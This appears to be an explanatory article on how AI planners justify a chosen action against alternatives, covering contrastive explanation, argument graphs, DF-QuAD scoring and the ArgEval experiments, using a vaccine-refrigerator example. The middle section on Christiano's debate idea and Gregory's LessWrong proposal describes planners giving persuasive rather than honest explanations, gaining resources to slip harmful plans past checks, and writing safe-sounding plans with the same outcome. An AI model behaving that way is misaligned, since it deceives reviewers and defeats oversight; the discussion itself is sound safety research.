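# How an AI planner can justify its chosen action against the alternatives, and how reviewers can check the justification

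## What does it mean to justify an action against its alternatives?

A planner is an AI system that chooses an action, or a sequence of actions called a plan, to reach a goal. The goal is a state that people want, such as two parcels being at two addresses. In automated planning, the classical branch of the subject, the planner is a program with a model of its surroundings. The model lists the conditions each action requires and the changes it causes, and the program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to the goal. These programs typically use heuristics, which are rough estimates of which steps look promising, according to the survey *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020). Other planners have no explicit model like this. Some are learned policies, trained to pick an action in each situation, and some are language models that work out steps in text and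 carry them out with software tools.

Usually more than one plan reaches the goal. If somebody asks a robot for a drink, any of several drinks will do, and the robot has to choose between plans that all work. Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues (2025), in *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans*, let a robot make that comparison on cost, expected duration and number of tasks. Decision theorists prefer a single scale, utility, which gives every outcome a number that is higher the better the outcome. When the outcome of an action *a* is uncertain, its expected utility is the average over the possible outcomes *o*, each weighted by its probability:

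EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

A planner's report that its action has the highest expected utility is only as reliable as the probabilities and values used to calculate it, so a person who doubts the choice will want to see those too.

Suppose a refrigerator holding a hospital's vaccines fails. The planner recommends moving the stock to another hospital rather than repairing the refrigerator on site or waiting for a replacement. The reviewer is the hospital's pharmacist, who must decide whether to accept the recommendation and could call a repair technician instead.

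### Explanation and justification

The pharmacist could ask for an explanation of how the planner came to its recommendation, or for a justification of why the recommendation is right. Miller (2017) takes this distinction from Biran and Cotton in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation. In their account, a justification gives the reasons why a decision is good and need not describe the process that produced it.

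An accurate explanation of an action can fail to justify it. Suppose the planner chose the move because its records show free space in the other hospital's refrigerator. That may accurately explain the choice, but it is worthless as a justification if the space filled up this morning. A colleague of the pharmacist might also build an excellent case for the move from considerations that played no part in the planner's computation, which would justify the move without explaining why the planner chose it. Whether a planner's stated reasons are its real ones is therefore a separate question from whether they justify the action.

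The philosopher of science Peter Lipton draws a similar distinction in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990). He defends the view that to explain something is to give its cause, which is different from giving a reason to believe it happened. For example, the speed at which a star is moving away explains the red-shift in its light, but the red-shift is an essential part of the evidence for that speed. The explanation is sound, but it can't serve as independent proof of the red-shift.

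People often want an AI system to both explain and justify its actions, but trying to justify an action can distort the explanation. Miller points out that the purpose of an explanation may differ between the system and the person receiving it. If the system's explanation is meant to win trust, a convincing but less likely explanation may serve that purpose better than the true one. This risk applies to any planner that justifies its own choice.

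### Why this rather than that?

Both kinds of answer normally respond to a contrastive question, such as "why this action rather than that one?". Philosophers call the thing that happened the fact and the thing that did not happen the foil. The foil matters because it changes which answer is right. Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years, but it does not explain why India had a famine when another country with the same drought did not. The government's failure to store food might explain that difference.

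In Lipton's own account, a good answer cites a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. His example is the philosopher David Lewis, who went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford. Lewis had good friends at both, so friendship does not explain the contrast. An invitation from Monash does, provided that Oxford sent none. The same test rules out many bad justifications. "The vaccines must stay cold" is true and important, but it does not justify moving them rather than repairing the refrigerator, since a repair would also keep them cold.

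Lipton writes that there is seldom a single difference between fact and foil, and that an account of contrastive explanation should say what to do when several differences work against each other. He leaves that problem open, and a planner nearly always faces it. Moving the vaccines gets them into a working refrigerator but exposes them to a journey, while a repair avoids the journey but depends on a spare part. Naming the difference that decided the choice may be enough to explain it, but a justification also has to show that the differences favoring the chosen action outweigh those favoring the alternative.

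Contrastive questions are easier to answer because they don't require a full explanation. In Miller's example, a program classifies pictures of arthropods, and six legs are enough to explain why it labelled one a beetle rather than a spider. A full explanation would also have to cover eyes, wings and stinger. But people often leave the alternative, or foil, unstated. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" could mean why she didn't leave it shut, why she didn't open the window instead, or why she didn't let Michael open it. Most authors Miller reviews hold that every why-question has an implicit foil. Van Bouwel and Weber disagree, because they think people also ask about plain facts out of curiosity, with no contrast in mind. The dispute hardly matters for a reviewer like the pharmacist, who has an alternative course of action in mind and can name it.

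A contrastive answer is easy to confuse with a counterfactual one. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) distinguishes counterfactual explanations, which identify the smallest change in the input that would have led to another outcome, from contrastive explanations, which describe the difference between two outcomes. For example, "With a technician already in the building, the planner would have recommended repair" is counterfactual. It helps the pharmacist understand the planner but doesn't yet show whether moving is better than repairing today.

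*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) describes a nurse-scheduling planner that has a set of policies and a penalty for breaking each. When a user questions an assignment, the program gives a simple contrastive answer. It works out what would have happened without the assignment and reports any undesirable event that would have followed. Scheduling one nurse for a night shift that needs three carries a penalty of seven points, and splitting a nurse's weekly days off carries a penalty of three. Merhout and Inclezan chose these numbers because they considered an understaffed shift a greater threat to the hospital than split days off. A nurse could follow every step of the answer and still reject it because she would have set the penalties differently, so a justification has to disclose such weights and leave them open to argument.

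### Arguments as a graph

An argument graph is a set of claims joined by links, where each link shows that one claim supports or attacks another. In the vaccine example, the central claim might be "move the stock". "The other hospital has a working refrigerator with room" supports it. "The vaccines may warm up on the road" attacks it, and "insulated boxes keep them cold for the whole journey" attacks that objection. Repairing and waiting have their own claims for and against. Some claims bear on more than one option. For example, not knowing when the refrigerator failed would be a concern for all three.

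Written reasoning, whether in a person's memo or in what a language model writes before its answer, normally runs in a single line. For example, the refrigerator has failed, warm vaccines spoil, and the other hospital has room, so the vaccines should be moved. Each step may be true, but a reader may not notice that the technician is missing from the argument. In a graph, a reviewer can see when an option has no supporting claims or an objection has no answer. The reviewer can also dispute one link and trace what depends on it without rereading everything. The claims in a graph can still be false, and a planner can leave things out of it too. Computer scientists have developed formal versions for planning. For example, *Argument Schemes for Explainable Planning* (2020) pairs arguments for a plan with critical questions, which are standard challenges that a user can put to those arguments.

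For the graph to justify an action against its alternatives, it must meet three demands:

1. Every alternative gets its strongest case, meaning the best version of that alternative with the best true arguments for it. It proves little to beat a repair that starts tomorrow if the technician could come at once and the staff could keep the vaccines in cool boxes until she finishes.
2. The set of alternatives is sufficient: beating every member gives good reason to think that no available action is clearly better. If the hospital's own laboratory has a half-empty refrigerator down the corridor, a flawless comparison of moving, repairing and waiting misses the best option.
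3. A reviewer can check the result, with the knowledge and the time that she really has.

### Where the idea comes from

The basic form of such a justification comes from research on explainable planning. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) lists questions that a planner should be able to answer, including why it did not do something else that the user would have done. Fox and colleagues wanted the planner to show that the user's alternative leads to no valid plan, or to one that is no better. They thought it unhelpful to retell the steps of the algorithm or reply that the action "got me closer to the goal". To test the alternative, the planner follows its plan up to the disputed point, substitutes the user's action, and plans again from there. If it can still reach the goal, the user can compare the two plans. Fox and colleagues add that the planner and the user need a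 common measure for this comparison, since one plan may take longer but cost less.

Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni (2018), in *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions*, built this into a system, XAI-PLAN, and described such a demonstration as a justification of the planner's choices. One of their examples shows why the user's alternative should be compared in its strongest form. The planner uses two trucks to deliver two parcels to two places, and the user wonders whether one truck would do. In a version where the second driver starts far away, replanning only from the user's action onwards gave a one-truck plan that took 186 time units, because the second driver still walked to the depot for no purpose. When the system also replanned the steps before the user's action, the walk disappeared and the one-truck plan took 104. A user who saw only the slower plan would have thought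 using one truck was much worse than it was.

In XAI-PLAN, the user supplies the alternatives by picking from a list of actions that are possible at the chosen point. Borgo and colleagues accept that the full range of alternatives may be infinite. They also expect a user's suggestion to improve the plan sometimes, since planners cannot reliably find the best plan for problems that involve time and continuous quantities. The demonstration therefore shows only that the plan is no worse than what this user suggested, which falls well short of meeting the second demand.

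Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, approached the subject by asking how people could control systems more capable than themselves. In Arbital's *Human arguments and AI control*, an essay from his blog, he considers defining an action as good to the extent that a person would judge it good after a detailed explanation of its advantages, disadvantages and alternatives. He compares this with a more familiar definition, in which the good action is the one a person would endorse after long and idealised reflection. Nobody can carry out idealised reflection, but people can read an explanation and judge the action, and developers can train a system on those judgments.

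A system trained on verdicts will produce whatever explanations people find most compelling, honest or not. If a bad action can have a more persuasive explanation than a good one, the definition counts the bad action as good. Christiano therefore asks whether people could reliably tell good actions from bad by explanations chosen only to be convincing. He thinks such explanations would have to cover the alternatives and the evidence against the conclusion, and would then look more like arguments. Different parts of an explanation could serve different goals, so one system could recommend an action and another present its drawbacks.

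Christiano does not claim to know the answer and suggests testing the question with humans. In his experiment, the experts care nothing for the user or the truth, and the user has little time or knowledge and controls only what the experts are rewarded for. She could have one expert recommend an action and another attack the recommendation, then reward whichever persuades her. If she decides nearly as well as the experts would have on her behalf, the method works, at least among humans. Even then, Christiano warns, human experts may be too polite or too poor at deception to stand in for an AI system. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) later turned the two-expert arrangement into a training method, in which two AI agents argue over a question or a proposed action and a human judges which gave the most true and useful information.

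Another way to address the same danger is to stop rewarding persuasion. In *Suggestion for safe AI structure (Curated Transparent Decisions)*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, Gregory (2023) proposed training a system to produce graphs of logical reasoning and scoring it only on whether the facts are accurate, the logic is consistent and the reasoning is complete. The score would not drop even if a graph recommended killing everyone. Other systems would then add the expected consequences of each action, verify that every step follows, and remove whatever conflicts with human values. A non-AI system would carry out what remained. Gregory reasoned that the planner would have no incentive to lie about what it is trying to do, because it is not rewarded when people act on its advice.

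The post reports no experiment, and commenters soon pointed out weaknesses. noggin-scratcher compared the pruning step to "draw the rest of the owl", because building a checker that can reliably tell whether an action is aligned is almost the whole problem. The commenter the gears to ascension asked where the training data would come from and how anyone would verify logic outside a formal language. In messy real settings, the commenter argued, such verification tends either to gain nothing or to grow unmanageably large. Raemon, a moderator, objected that a system too restricted to help with anything is "a very expensive rock", and that one strong enough to have new ideas might develop dangerous aims as a side effect.

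While drafting a reply to Raemon, Gregory found a worse problem. The planner might accept a lower score on one decision to gain resources that raise its scores on later ones, and it would then have a reason to get a harmful plan past the checks. He conceded that his design might only be "kicking the can down the road". One repair he tried was to ask the planner again with safety constraints whenever a plan looked harmful, and to reward it for both versions. But he suspected this would only teach it to write a second plan that sounded safe and had the same outcome.

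He gave noggin-scratcher a more modest defence. He wanted to keep training from pushing a system towards extreme failures and to get an output that somebody could verify, not to solve alignment. He agreed that verifying the output was a problem in itself, but said there had to be something to verify first.

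## How can a planner build the argument graph?

A planner with an explicit model of its surroundings already has much of the material for an argument graph. A program can turn the model's entries for each action into arguments by filling in templates called argument schemes. Each scheme has a standard pattern of premises and a conclusion, along with critical questions that each test one premise.

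### Templates for a plan

Mahesar (2021), in *Argument Schemes and Dialogue for Explainable Planning*, a paper with Simon Parsons, sets out four schemes for classical planning:

- An action argument has a single premise, that the current state meets the action's requirements. It concludes that the planner can execute the action now.
- A state argument takes the current state, removes the facts that an action makes false and adds the facts that it makes true. It concludes that the resulting state comes about.
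- A goal argument has two premises: the action leads to a certain next state, and the goal holds in that state. It concludes that the action achieves the goal.
- A plan summary argument follows the steps from the initial state to the final one, where every goal holds. It concludes that the plan solves the problem.

Mahesar illustrates them with the blocks world, a standard toy problem in which a planner stacks lettered blocks on a table. At the start, block A is on B, B is on C, and C is on the table. The goal is to have C on A, with A and B on the table. The plan has three steps: take A off B, take B off C, and put C on A. The action argument for the opening step runs as follows:

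1. Taking A off B requires that A is on B and that nothing is on A.
2. At present C is on the table, B is on C, A is on B, and nothing is on A.
3. The present state therefore meets the requirements.
4. So the planner can take A off B now.

The goal argument for the same step adds that A then stands on the table, which is one of the goals.

The user can ask four critical questions, one for each scheme: whether the plan can be a solution, whether a given action is possible, whether a given state can come about, and whether a given goal is achievable. Each question counts as an attack on an argument the planner has already given, and the planner responds by filling in the matching scheme. In Mahesar's sample dialogue, the user asks whether the plan can be a solution and receives the plan summary. She then asks whether taking A off B is possible, receives the argument above, and has no more questions.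 If the planner fails to construct an answer, the dialogue ends with the verdict that the plan is invalid.

These questions test whether a plan works, but none of them concerns an alternative. Once A is on the table, the planner could put it back on B. The requirements for this pointless move hold, so the action scheme produces an argument for it that is as sound as the argument for the next useful move. A plan that takes A off B, puts it back, takes it off again and then continues as before needs five steps instead of three, but it also survives all four critical questions.

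In the earlier version of the work, *Argument Schemes for Explainable Planning*, the action scheme also had premises about the action's result and the goal it achieves, and it concluded that the planner *should* execute the action. But those premises aren't enough for that conclusion, because a different action might achieve the same goal more efficiently. The 2021 version concludes only that the planner *can* execute the action, which does follow.

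Mahesar also shows that a rational user will accept the explanation of any valid plan. "Rational" here means that the user accepts whatever survives the exchange of attacks and treats as true only what the planning model contains. A pharmacist who knows that the road to the other hospital is closed has a good objection to moving the vaccines, but she can't raise it in this dialogue if the model lists the road as open.

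### Which arguments survive

To decide which arguments survive, Mahesar uses a theory that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. Dung ignores what the arguments are about. His framework consists only of a set of arguments and a record of which one attacks which, and it rests on three definitions:

- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks any member.
- A set defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker.
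- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.

A framework can have several conflicting admissible sets, so Mahesar uses a more cautious standard, the grounded extension. To find it, a program starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, adds every argument that these defend, and repeats until it can add no more. In the blocks-world dialogue, nothing attacks the action argument, and it defeats the question that the user raised against the plan summary. The grounded extension therefore includes both the action argument and the plan summary.

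Dung's definitions can also handle rival actions if each action attacks the other. Suppose the hospital will either move the vaccines or repair the refrigerator, but not both. The insulated boxes answer the objection that the vaccines may warm up on the road, but nobody has answered the objection that the technician may not have the spare part. The grounded extension then contains "move" and excludes "repair". It would also exclude "repair" if the only unanswered objection were that the hospital would pay a small fee for the technician's parking, because the framework doesn't distinguish strong attacks from weak ones.

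If somebody replies that the technician carries the part in her van, "move" and "repair" each belong to an admissible set, and the grounded extension contains neither. The pharmacist learns that both actions are defensible, but not which has the stronger case or by how much.

*Explainable Decision Making with Lean and Argumentative Explanations* (Fan and Toni, 2022) brings alternatives into this kind of framework by comparing the goals each one meets. An option is strongly dominant if it meets every goal, and dominant if it meets every goal that any option meets. It is weakly dominant if no other option meets all the same goals and at least one more. In the paper's example, someone wants a room in London that is cheap and near. A university hall is both, a hotel is only near, and the Ritz is neither, so the hall is strongly dominant.

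Fan and Toni then offer two kinds of explanation for the choice. A lean explanation gives only the elements of the decision, such as the goals that the option meets. A financial adviser, for example, might recommend bonds because they offer stability and low risk. An argumentative explanation also gives the reasoning behind the choice, as a dispute between two imaginary players. The proponent claims that bonds are a good choice, and the opponent questions whether they are stable and low in risk. The proponent answers that bonds are stable because they bring a regular income, and low in risk because they are diverse. Fan and Toni prove that the good options under their criteria are the ones with admissible arguments, and that the lean explanation can always be extracted from the argumentative one. A reviewer could therefore start with the lean version and read the dispute only if she has doubts.

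This approach works well when one option meets all the goals that the others do. The vaccine example is harder because moving and repairing each meet a goal that the other misses, so both are weakly dominant but neither is dominant. Fan and Toni also allow preferences between goals, with a criterion that generalises the lexicographic method. That method compares options on the most important goal and uses the next only to break ties. It would give the pharmacist an answer, but the top goal would outrank any number of goals below it. A planner has to put weights on its arguments to say that a large advantage in one respect makes up for a small disadvantage in another.

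### Putting weights on arguments

A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework does this. "Bipolar" means that arguments can support each other as well as attack each other. Formally, the framework has four parts, ⟨*A*, *R*⁻, *R*⁺, *τ*⟩:

- *A* is a finite set of arguments.
- *R*⁻ is the set of attacks, each a pair consisting of an attacker and its target.
- *R*⁺ is the set of supports, which are pairs of the same kind. No pair is both an attack and a support.
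- *τ* gives each argument a base score from 0 to 1, its weight before anyone counts its supporters and attackers.

A further rule, which specialists call a gradual semantics, turns base scores into strengths. A common choice is DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate), which Antonio Rago and colleagues introduced in 2016. It has two steps. The first step combines the strengths *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ of all the supporters of an argument into one number:

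F(*v*₁, …, *v*ₙ) = 1 − (1 − *v*₁) × … × (1 − *v*ₙ)

The same formula combines the attackers. If there are none, F is 0. Two supporters of 0.5 each give 0.75, so extra support always raises the total, but by less and less, and the total never exceeds 1.

The second step compares the combined support *v*ₛ with the combined attack *v*ₐ and adjusts the base score *v*₀:

- If *v*ₛ ≥ *v*ₐ, strength = *v*₀ + (1 − *v*₀) × (*v*ₛ − *v*ₐ)
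- If *v*ₐ > *v*ₛ, strength = *v*₀ − *v*₀ × (*v*ₐ − *v*ₛ)

When support outweighs attack, an argument's strength rises from its base score towards 1, and when attack outweighs support, it falls towards 0. In a graph without loops, the calculation starts with the arguments with no supporters or attackers and works inwards to the action.

In the vaccine example, with invented figures, "Move" starts from a neutral base score of 0.5. The free space in the other hospital's refrigerator supports it, with a base score of 0.8. The risk of warming on the road attacks it, with a base score of 0.6, but the insulated boxes attack that objection, with a base score of 0.5.

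- Warming on the road: 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- Move: 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.75

"Repair" also starts from 0.5. The fact that the vaccines avoid a journey supports it at 0.6, and the doubt about the spare part attacks it at 0.4.

- Repair: 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.60

The planner recommends moving the vaccines, by a score of 0.75 to 0.60. But it has left out the claim that the pharmacy's large ice boxes, which are too heavy to transport, would keep the stock cold until the technician finishes. Suppose this claim supports "repair" at 0.8.

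- Combined support for repair: 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.92
- Repair: 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.92 − 0.4) = 0.76

Repairing now scores higher, 0.76 to 0.75. Every claim in the first graph remains with the same base score, and both calculations were correct. The recommendation changed because the first graph was missing one argument.

The size of the gap also depends on the rule. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) describes both DF-QuAD and another rule, quadratic energy. Quadratic energy subtracts the total strength of the attackers from that of the supporters to get a number *z*. It then moves the base score towards 1 if *z* is positive, or towards 0 if *z* is negative, by the fraction *z*² / (1 + *z*²) of the remaining distance. With the invented figures above, "move" has a strength of about 0.55 and "repair" about 0.52. The ice boxes raise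 "repair" to 0.75, so it leads by about 0.20, compared with 0.01 under DF-QuAD.

The two rules can rank the same options differently. Suppose two arguments of strength 0.5 support one option, a single argument of strength 0.8 supports its rival, and there are no arguments against either. DF-QuAD combines the two 0.5s into 0.75, which is less than 0.8, but quadratic energy adds them to get 1.0, which is more. A reviewer who sees only the final strengths cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the arguments and how much from the rule.

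### A graph for each option

In the vaccine example, a human author invented the arguments and the scores. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, use a language model to produce both from written policies, such as clinical guidelines. Their system, ArgEval, prepares a general graph for every option in advance and then adapts the graphs to each case. The preparation has four steps:

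1. A language model reads the guidelines in short passages and compiles a list of the options they mention. It also records where each one appears and which options are variants of others.
2. For each option, the model reads the relevant passages and writes arguments for and against. The graph is a tree with the option at its root. It can be one level deep, with only direct supporters and attackers, or two levels deep, with arguments about those arguments as well.
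3. The model gives each argument a base score. The option itself either gets a neutral 0.5 or a score from the model.
4. The model writes down when each argument applies and then turns this into a condition that a program can check. For example, one argument against surgery applies only if the tumour involves a critical area of the brain or the patient scores below 50 on the Karnofsky scale, a measure of how well patients manage daily life.

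When a case arrives, the language model only extracts the relevant facts from the description. A program then deletes every argument whose condition the case doesn't meet, along with the arguments beneath it in the graph. In a hospital's general graph for "move", for instance, the objection about warming on the road might apply only to journeys of more than half an hour. After the deletions, the program calculates the strength of each option with DF-QuAD. Dejl and colleagues describe the remaining graph as a faithful explanation because the strengths come directly from it.

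The model can also follow an argument scheme when it writes the arguments. Dejl and colleagues worked with an expert to develop one for medical treatments. Its critical questions are whether the patient has any reason to avoid the treatment, whether the guidelines show a net benefit for this patient, and whether an incompatible alternative would serve the patient better. Unlike Mahesar's questions, the last one makes a direct comparison with alternatives part of the case for an option.

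Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. An oncologist helped them choose four facts that matter for treatment: age, general fitness, the tumour's location and a genetic marker. They added the patient's sex, which should make no difference. All combinations of the chosen values gave 360 synthetic patients, and a language model wrote a short description of each. The guidelines produced 179 possible treatments, which the researchers cut to nine common ones, giving 3,240 patient-treatment pairs. They labelled every pair "recommended", "maybe recommended" or "not recommended" using a set of rules that the oncologist reviewed.

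The main measure was the share of scores that matched the label. "Recommended" matches any score from 0.5 to 1, "maybe recommended" any score from 0.25 to 0.75, and "not recommended" any score from 0 to 0.5. The ranges overlap to reflect uncertainty in medicine, but this also makes the test lenient, since a score of 0.4 matches both "maybe recommended" and "not recommended". Because the labels come from rules, a high share of matches shows agreement with those rules, not that patients would do better.

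The researchers ran ArgEval in eight settings with each of two language models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. For comparison, they asked each model for a score directly, without a graph.

| Levels in the graph | Who scores the option itself? | Argument scheme? | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | – | – | 0.8775 | 0.8630 |
| 1 | Nobody (fixed at 0.5) | No | 0.6910 | 0.8812 |
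| 1 | Nobody (fixed at 0.5) | Yes | 0.8009 | 0.8623 |
| 1 | The model | No | 0.4432 | 0.7417 |
| 1 | The model | Yes | 0.6923 | 0.7497 |
| 2 | Nobody (fixed at 0.5) | No | 0.8485 | 0.7886 |
| 2 | Nobody (fixed at 0.5) | Yes | 0.7006 | 0.8818 |
| 2 | The model | No | 0.5244 | 0.6284 |
| 2 | The model | Yes | 0.6914 | 0.7694 |

ArgEval's best result, 0.8818, beat the plain version of the same model by about 61 labels out of 3,240 and plain gpt-oss-20b by about 14. The lead is small given that it comes from the best of sixteen results, and with gpt-oss-20b, every version of ArgEval did worse than the plain model. We can fairly conclude that a graph need not reduce accuracy, but not that it improves accuracy.

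The variation between settings is much larger than that lead. In the worst setting, fewer than half of the scores matched. Letting the model score the option itself reduced accuracy in every comparison, probably because a treatment that is good in general can still be wrong for a particular patient. Where the option's score stayed at 0.5, the argument scheme had no consistent effect. It improved gpt-oss-20b's one-level graphs by eleven points and made its two-level graphs fifteen points worse, but did the opposite with Qwen3-30B. Anyone setting up such a system for a new task would therefore need labelled cases to choose the settings.

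Dejl and colleagues think the instability comes from building each graph only once, so that a mistake in it affects every patient. This fits their results with an adapted version of ArgLLM, an earlier method in which a language model writes a new graph for each case. Its scores stayed between 0.82 and 0.87 in all settings, but its models wrote at least 19 million tokens (words or pieces of words). ArgEval's models wrote at most 2.3 million, fewer than the plain models did. ArgEval's shared graphs also let users correct a mistake once for all later cases.

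### What makes the difference between two options

A graph with dozens of arguments contains the reason the planner chose one action over another, but a reviewer may struggle to find it. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, calculate how much each argument contributes to the gap between two options by subtracting its influence on the alternative from its influence on the chosen option. Earlier methods measured influence on one option at a time. A positive result means that the argument favours the chosen option, and a result near zero means that it doesn't help to decide between them.

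There are three ways to measure the influence of an argument on an option:

- Removal: delete the argument and see how much the option's strength changes.
- Gradient: change the argument's base score very slightly and see how fast the option's strength changes in response.
- Shapley: add the arguments to the graph in every possible order, and average the change in the option's strength at the moment when this argument joins. The name comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who devised the method for dividing the winnings of a game among its players.

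The table shows all three applied to the 0.15 gap between "move" and "repair", before anyone mentions the ice boxes. The figures follow from the invented scores above.

| Argument | Removal | Gradient | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other hospital has room (supports move) | +0.40 | +0.50 | +0.400 |
| The vaccines may warm on the road (attacks move) | −0.15 | −0.25 | −0.225 |
| Insulated boxes keep them cold (attacks the warming objection) | +0.15 | +0.30 | +0.075 |
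| The vaccines avoid a journey (supports repair) | −0.30 | −0.50 | −0.300 |
| The spare part may be missing (attacks repair) | +0.20 | +0.50 | +0.200 |

The pharmacist can use each measure to answer a different question. Removal shows what would happen if a claim turned out to be false. The insulated boxes score +0.15, which is the whole gap, so without them the two actions would tie at 0.60. The gradient shows which scores would affect the gap most if they were slightly off. A small error about the spare part would shift the gap as much as the same error about the free space. The Shapley column divides the whole gap among the arguments, so its entries add up to 0.15. The removal entries add up to 0.30, so they can't be read as shares of the gap. The boxes get a smaller Shapley score because they make a difference only when the objection about the road is already in the graph, which is true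 for half of the orders in which the arguments can be added.

The measures can also disagree about the direction of an argument's influence. Yin and colleagues construct a small graph in which one argument has positive gradient and Shapley scores for the contrast, yet deleting it widens the gap. Only the removal score is certain to match the effect of deleting an argument. A planner that reports such scores therefore has to specify which measure it used.

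Yin and colleagues show that subtraction is the only way to combine the two influences that meets three reasonable requirements. Swapping the two options should change only the score's sign. If an argument has no influence on the alternative, its score should equal its influence on the chosen option. Scores should also add up across a chain, so that the score for moving over waiting equals the score for moving over repairing plus the score for repairing over waiting. Because of this third requirement, a program comparing 20 options needs to calculate scores for only 19 of the 190 pairs and can get the rest by addition.

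Their main example is a simplified medical graph with no clinical validation. Five symptoms or test results support or attack three diagnoses, and the diagnoses support or attack three treatments, which also attack each other. Every argument has a base score of 0.5. Under quadratic energy, antiviral therapy has a final strength of 0.3564, antibiotic therapy 0.2368 and a bronchodilator, which opens the airways, 0.1479. All three fall below their base score because one diagnosis supports each treatment, while two diagnoses and the other two treatments attack it. The antiviral is therefore recommended because the other treatments score lower, even though the case against it is stronger than the case for it.

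The patient asks why she should take the antiviral rather than the antibiotic. Yin and colleagues use Shapley scores to explain the gap of 0.1196 between the two treatments' strengths. Among the symptoms and tests, a positive PCR test counts most in favour of the antiviral. It supports the diagnosis of viral pneumonia, which supports the antiviral and attacks the antibiotic. It also attacks the diagnosis of bacterial pneumonia, which supports the antibiotic and attacks the antiviral. A raised white blood cell count is the strongest factor against the antiviral in this comparison, because it strengthens the antibiotic. It hardly affects the antiviral's own strength, so an explanation of the antiviral alone would barely mention it.

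Asthma attacks both treatments, since neither helps with it, and weakens them by similar amounts, so its two influences nearly cancel when the program subtracts one from the other. Asthma also fails Lipton's test for contrastive explanations. It can't explain the choice between the treatments, just as having friends at both universities can't explain why David Lewis went to Monash. The scores of all the arguments other than the antiviral and the antibiotic add up to 0.1123. The small remainder comes from the attacks between those two treatments, which weaken the antibiotic slightly more than the antiviral.

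A second experiment tested whether the method finds a reason that the researchers had planted. They changed the labels in records of criminal defendants so that many African-American defendants had a higher risk category than before. Then they trained a small neural network on the altered records and translated it into an argument graph. For one defendant whom the network rated as medium risk, race had the least influence of eight features on the "medium" rating considered alone, but the most influence on why the rating was medium rather than low. In 141 cases where changing only the defendant's race would have changed the rating from medium to low, the average rank of race rose from 5.16 for the rating alone to 2.62 for the comparison with low, where 1 is the most influential. Race therefore didn't always rank first, and a reviewer who read only the top line would sometimes have missed it.

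These results concern what the scores identify, so they don't show whether people understand the scores or make better decisions with them. Yin and colleagues plan user studies to test whether contrastive explanations improve people's understanding of the graphs.

### What goes into the graph

The main weakness of all these methods is that the result can only be as good as the arguments and base scores that go in. Han and colleagues provide some evidence of how much this matters by testing how well systems predict the outcomes of real debates, such as whether an online comment changed somebody's mind or whether the petitioner won a Supreme Court case. Across six collections of debates, a plain language model was right 74.38% of the time. ArgLLM, which has the language model generate the supporting and attacking arguments itself, was right 65.69% of the time with one level of arguments and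 64.64% with two.

Han and colleagues then built another system, Qnt-Arg, in which the model writes arguments from the point of view of the debate's actual participants. A separate decision model, which outputs probabilities instead of text, scores the arguments and supplies a starting score for the answer. Qnt-Arg reached 78.41% accuracy. Both systems combine argument strengths with the same kind of rule, so most of the difference of nearly 14 points must come from the arguments and the scores. Much of the gain comes from the decision model, which was right 76.99% of the time without a graph.

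ArgEval and ArgLLM get their base scores by asking a language model for a number. Dejl and colleagues chose this approach because it had outperformed more complicated ones in earlier research, but the numbers don't come from measurements, and small changes in them can decide a close case. In the vaccine example, "repair" comes out ahead when the argument about the ice boxes has a base score of 0.80. At 0.75 the two actions would tie, and few people could justify choosing one of those scores over the other.

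How a planner divides up its reasons also affects the result. Suppose it splits the claim that the other hospital has a working refrigerator with room into two, one that the refrigerator works and one that it has room, and gives each 0.8. DF-QuAD treats them as separate reasons and combines them into 0.96. "Move" rises from 0.75 to 0.83 and overtakes "repair" again, although the planner has learned nothing new about either hospital.

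## When does the chosen action outweigh the strongest case for an alternative?

A planner can accidentally make its choice look good by comparing it with a poor version of the alternative, as the example of the two trucks showed. It therefore has to find the best version of the alternative before it works out whether the chosen action's advantages outweigh its disadvantages.

### Planning again with the reviewer's alternative

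The most direct method is to have the planner make the best plan it can that follows the reviewer's suggestion. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) turns the reviewer's question into a constraint. If she asks why the plan leaves out a certain action, the program adds a new fact to the goals, "this action has been done", which only that action can make true, so any successful plan must include it. Other constraints ban an action, replace it with another, change the order of two actions or confine one to a time window. The same planner solves the restricted problem, and the reviewer sees both plans side by side with their costs and can then add more constraints.

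In one running example, two robots called Tom and Jerry store pallets in a warehouse. The original plan takes 20.0 minutes, and Jerry carries both pallets. A user asks why Tom doesn't load the second one. If Tom must load it, the best plan the program finds takes 23.5 minutes, which is 3.5 minutes longer than the original.

The constraint can force the user's action into the plan without serving the user's purpose. When a user asks why Tom doesn't prepare shelf 4, the new plan has him prepare it and then continues much as before, with nothing placed there. Krarup and colleagues tried a stricter constraint, which requires a chain of causes from the suggested action to one of the goals. In the resulting plan, Tom puts a pallet down on shelf 4 and immediately picks it up again. This satisfies the constraint, but the stop is useless and the plan now takes 29.0 minutes. Borgo and colleagues found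 a similar problem in their truck example. The user wanted to keep one truck in reserve, and asked for the first parcel to go into the other parcel's truck. When the planner started again from the beginning, it swapped the parcels and sent out both trucks.

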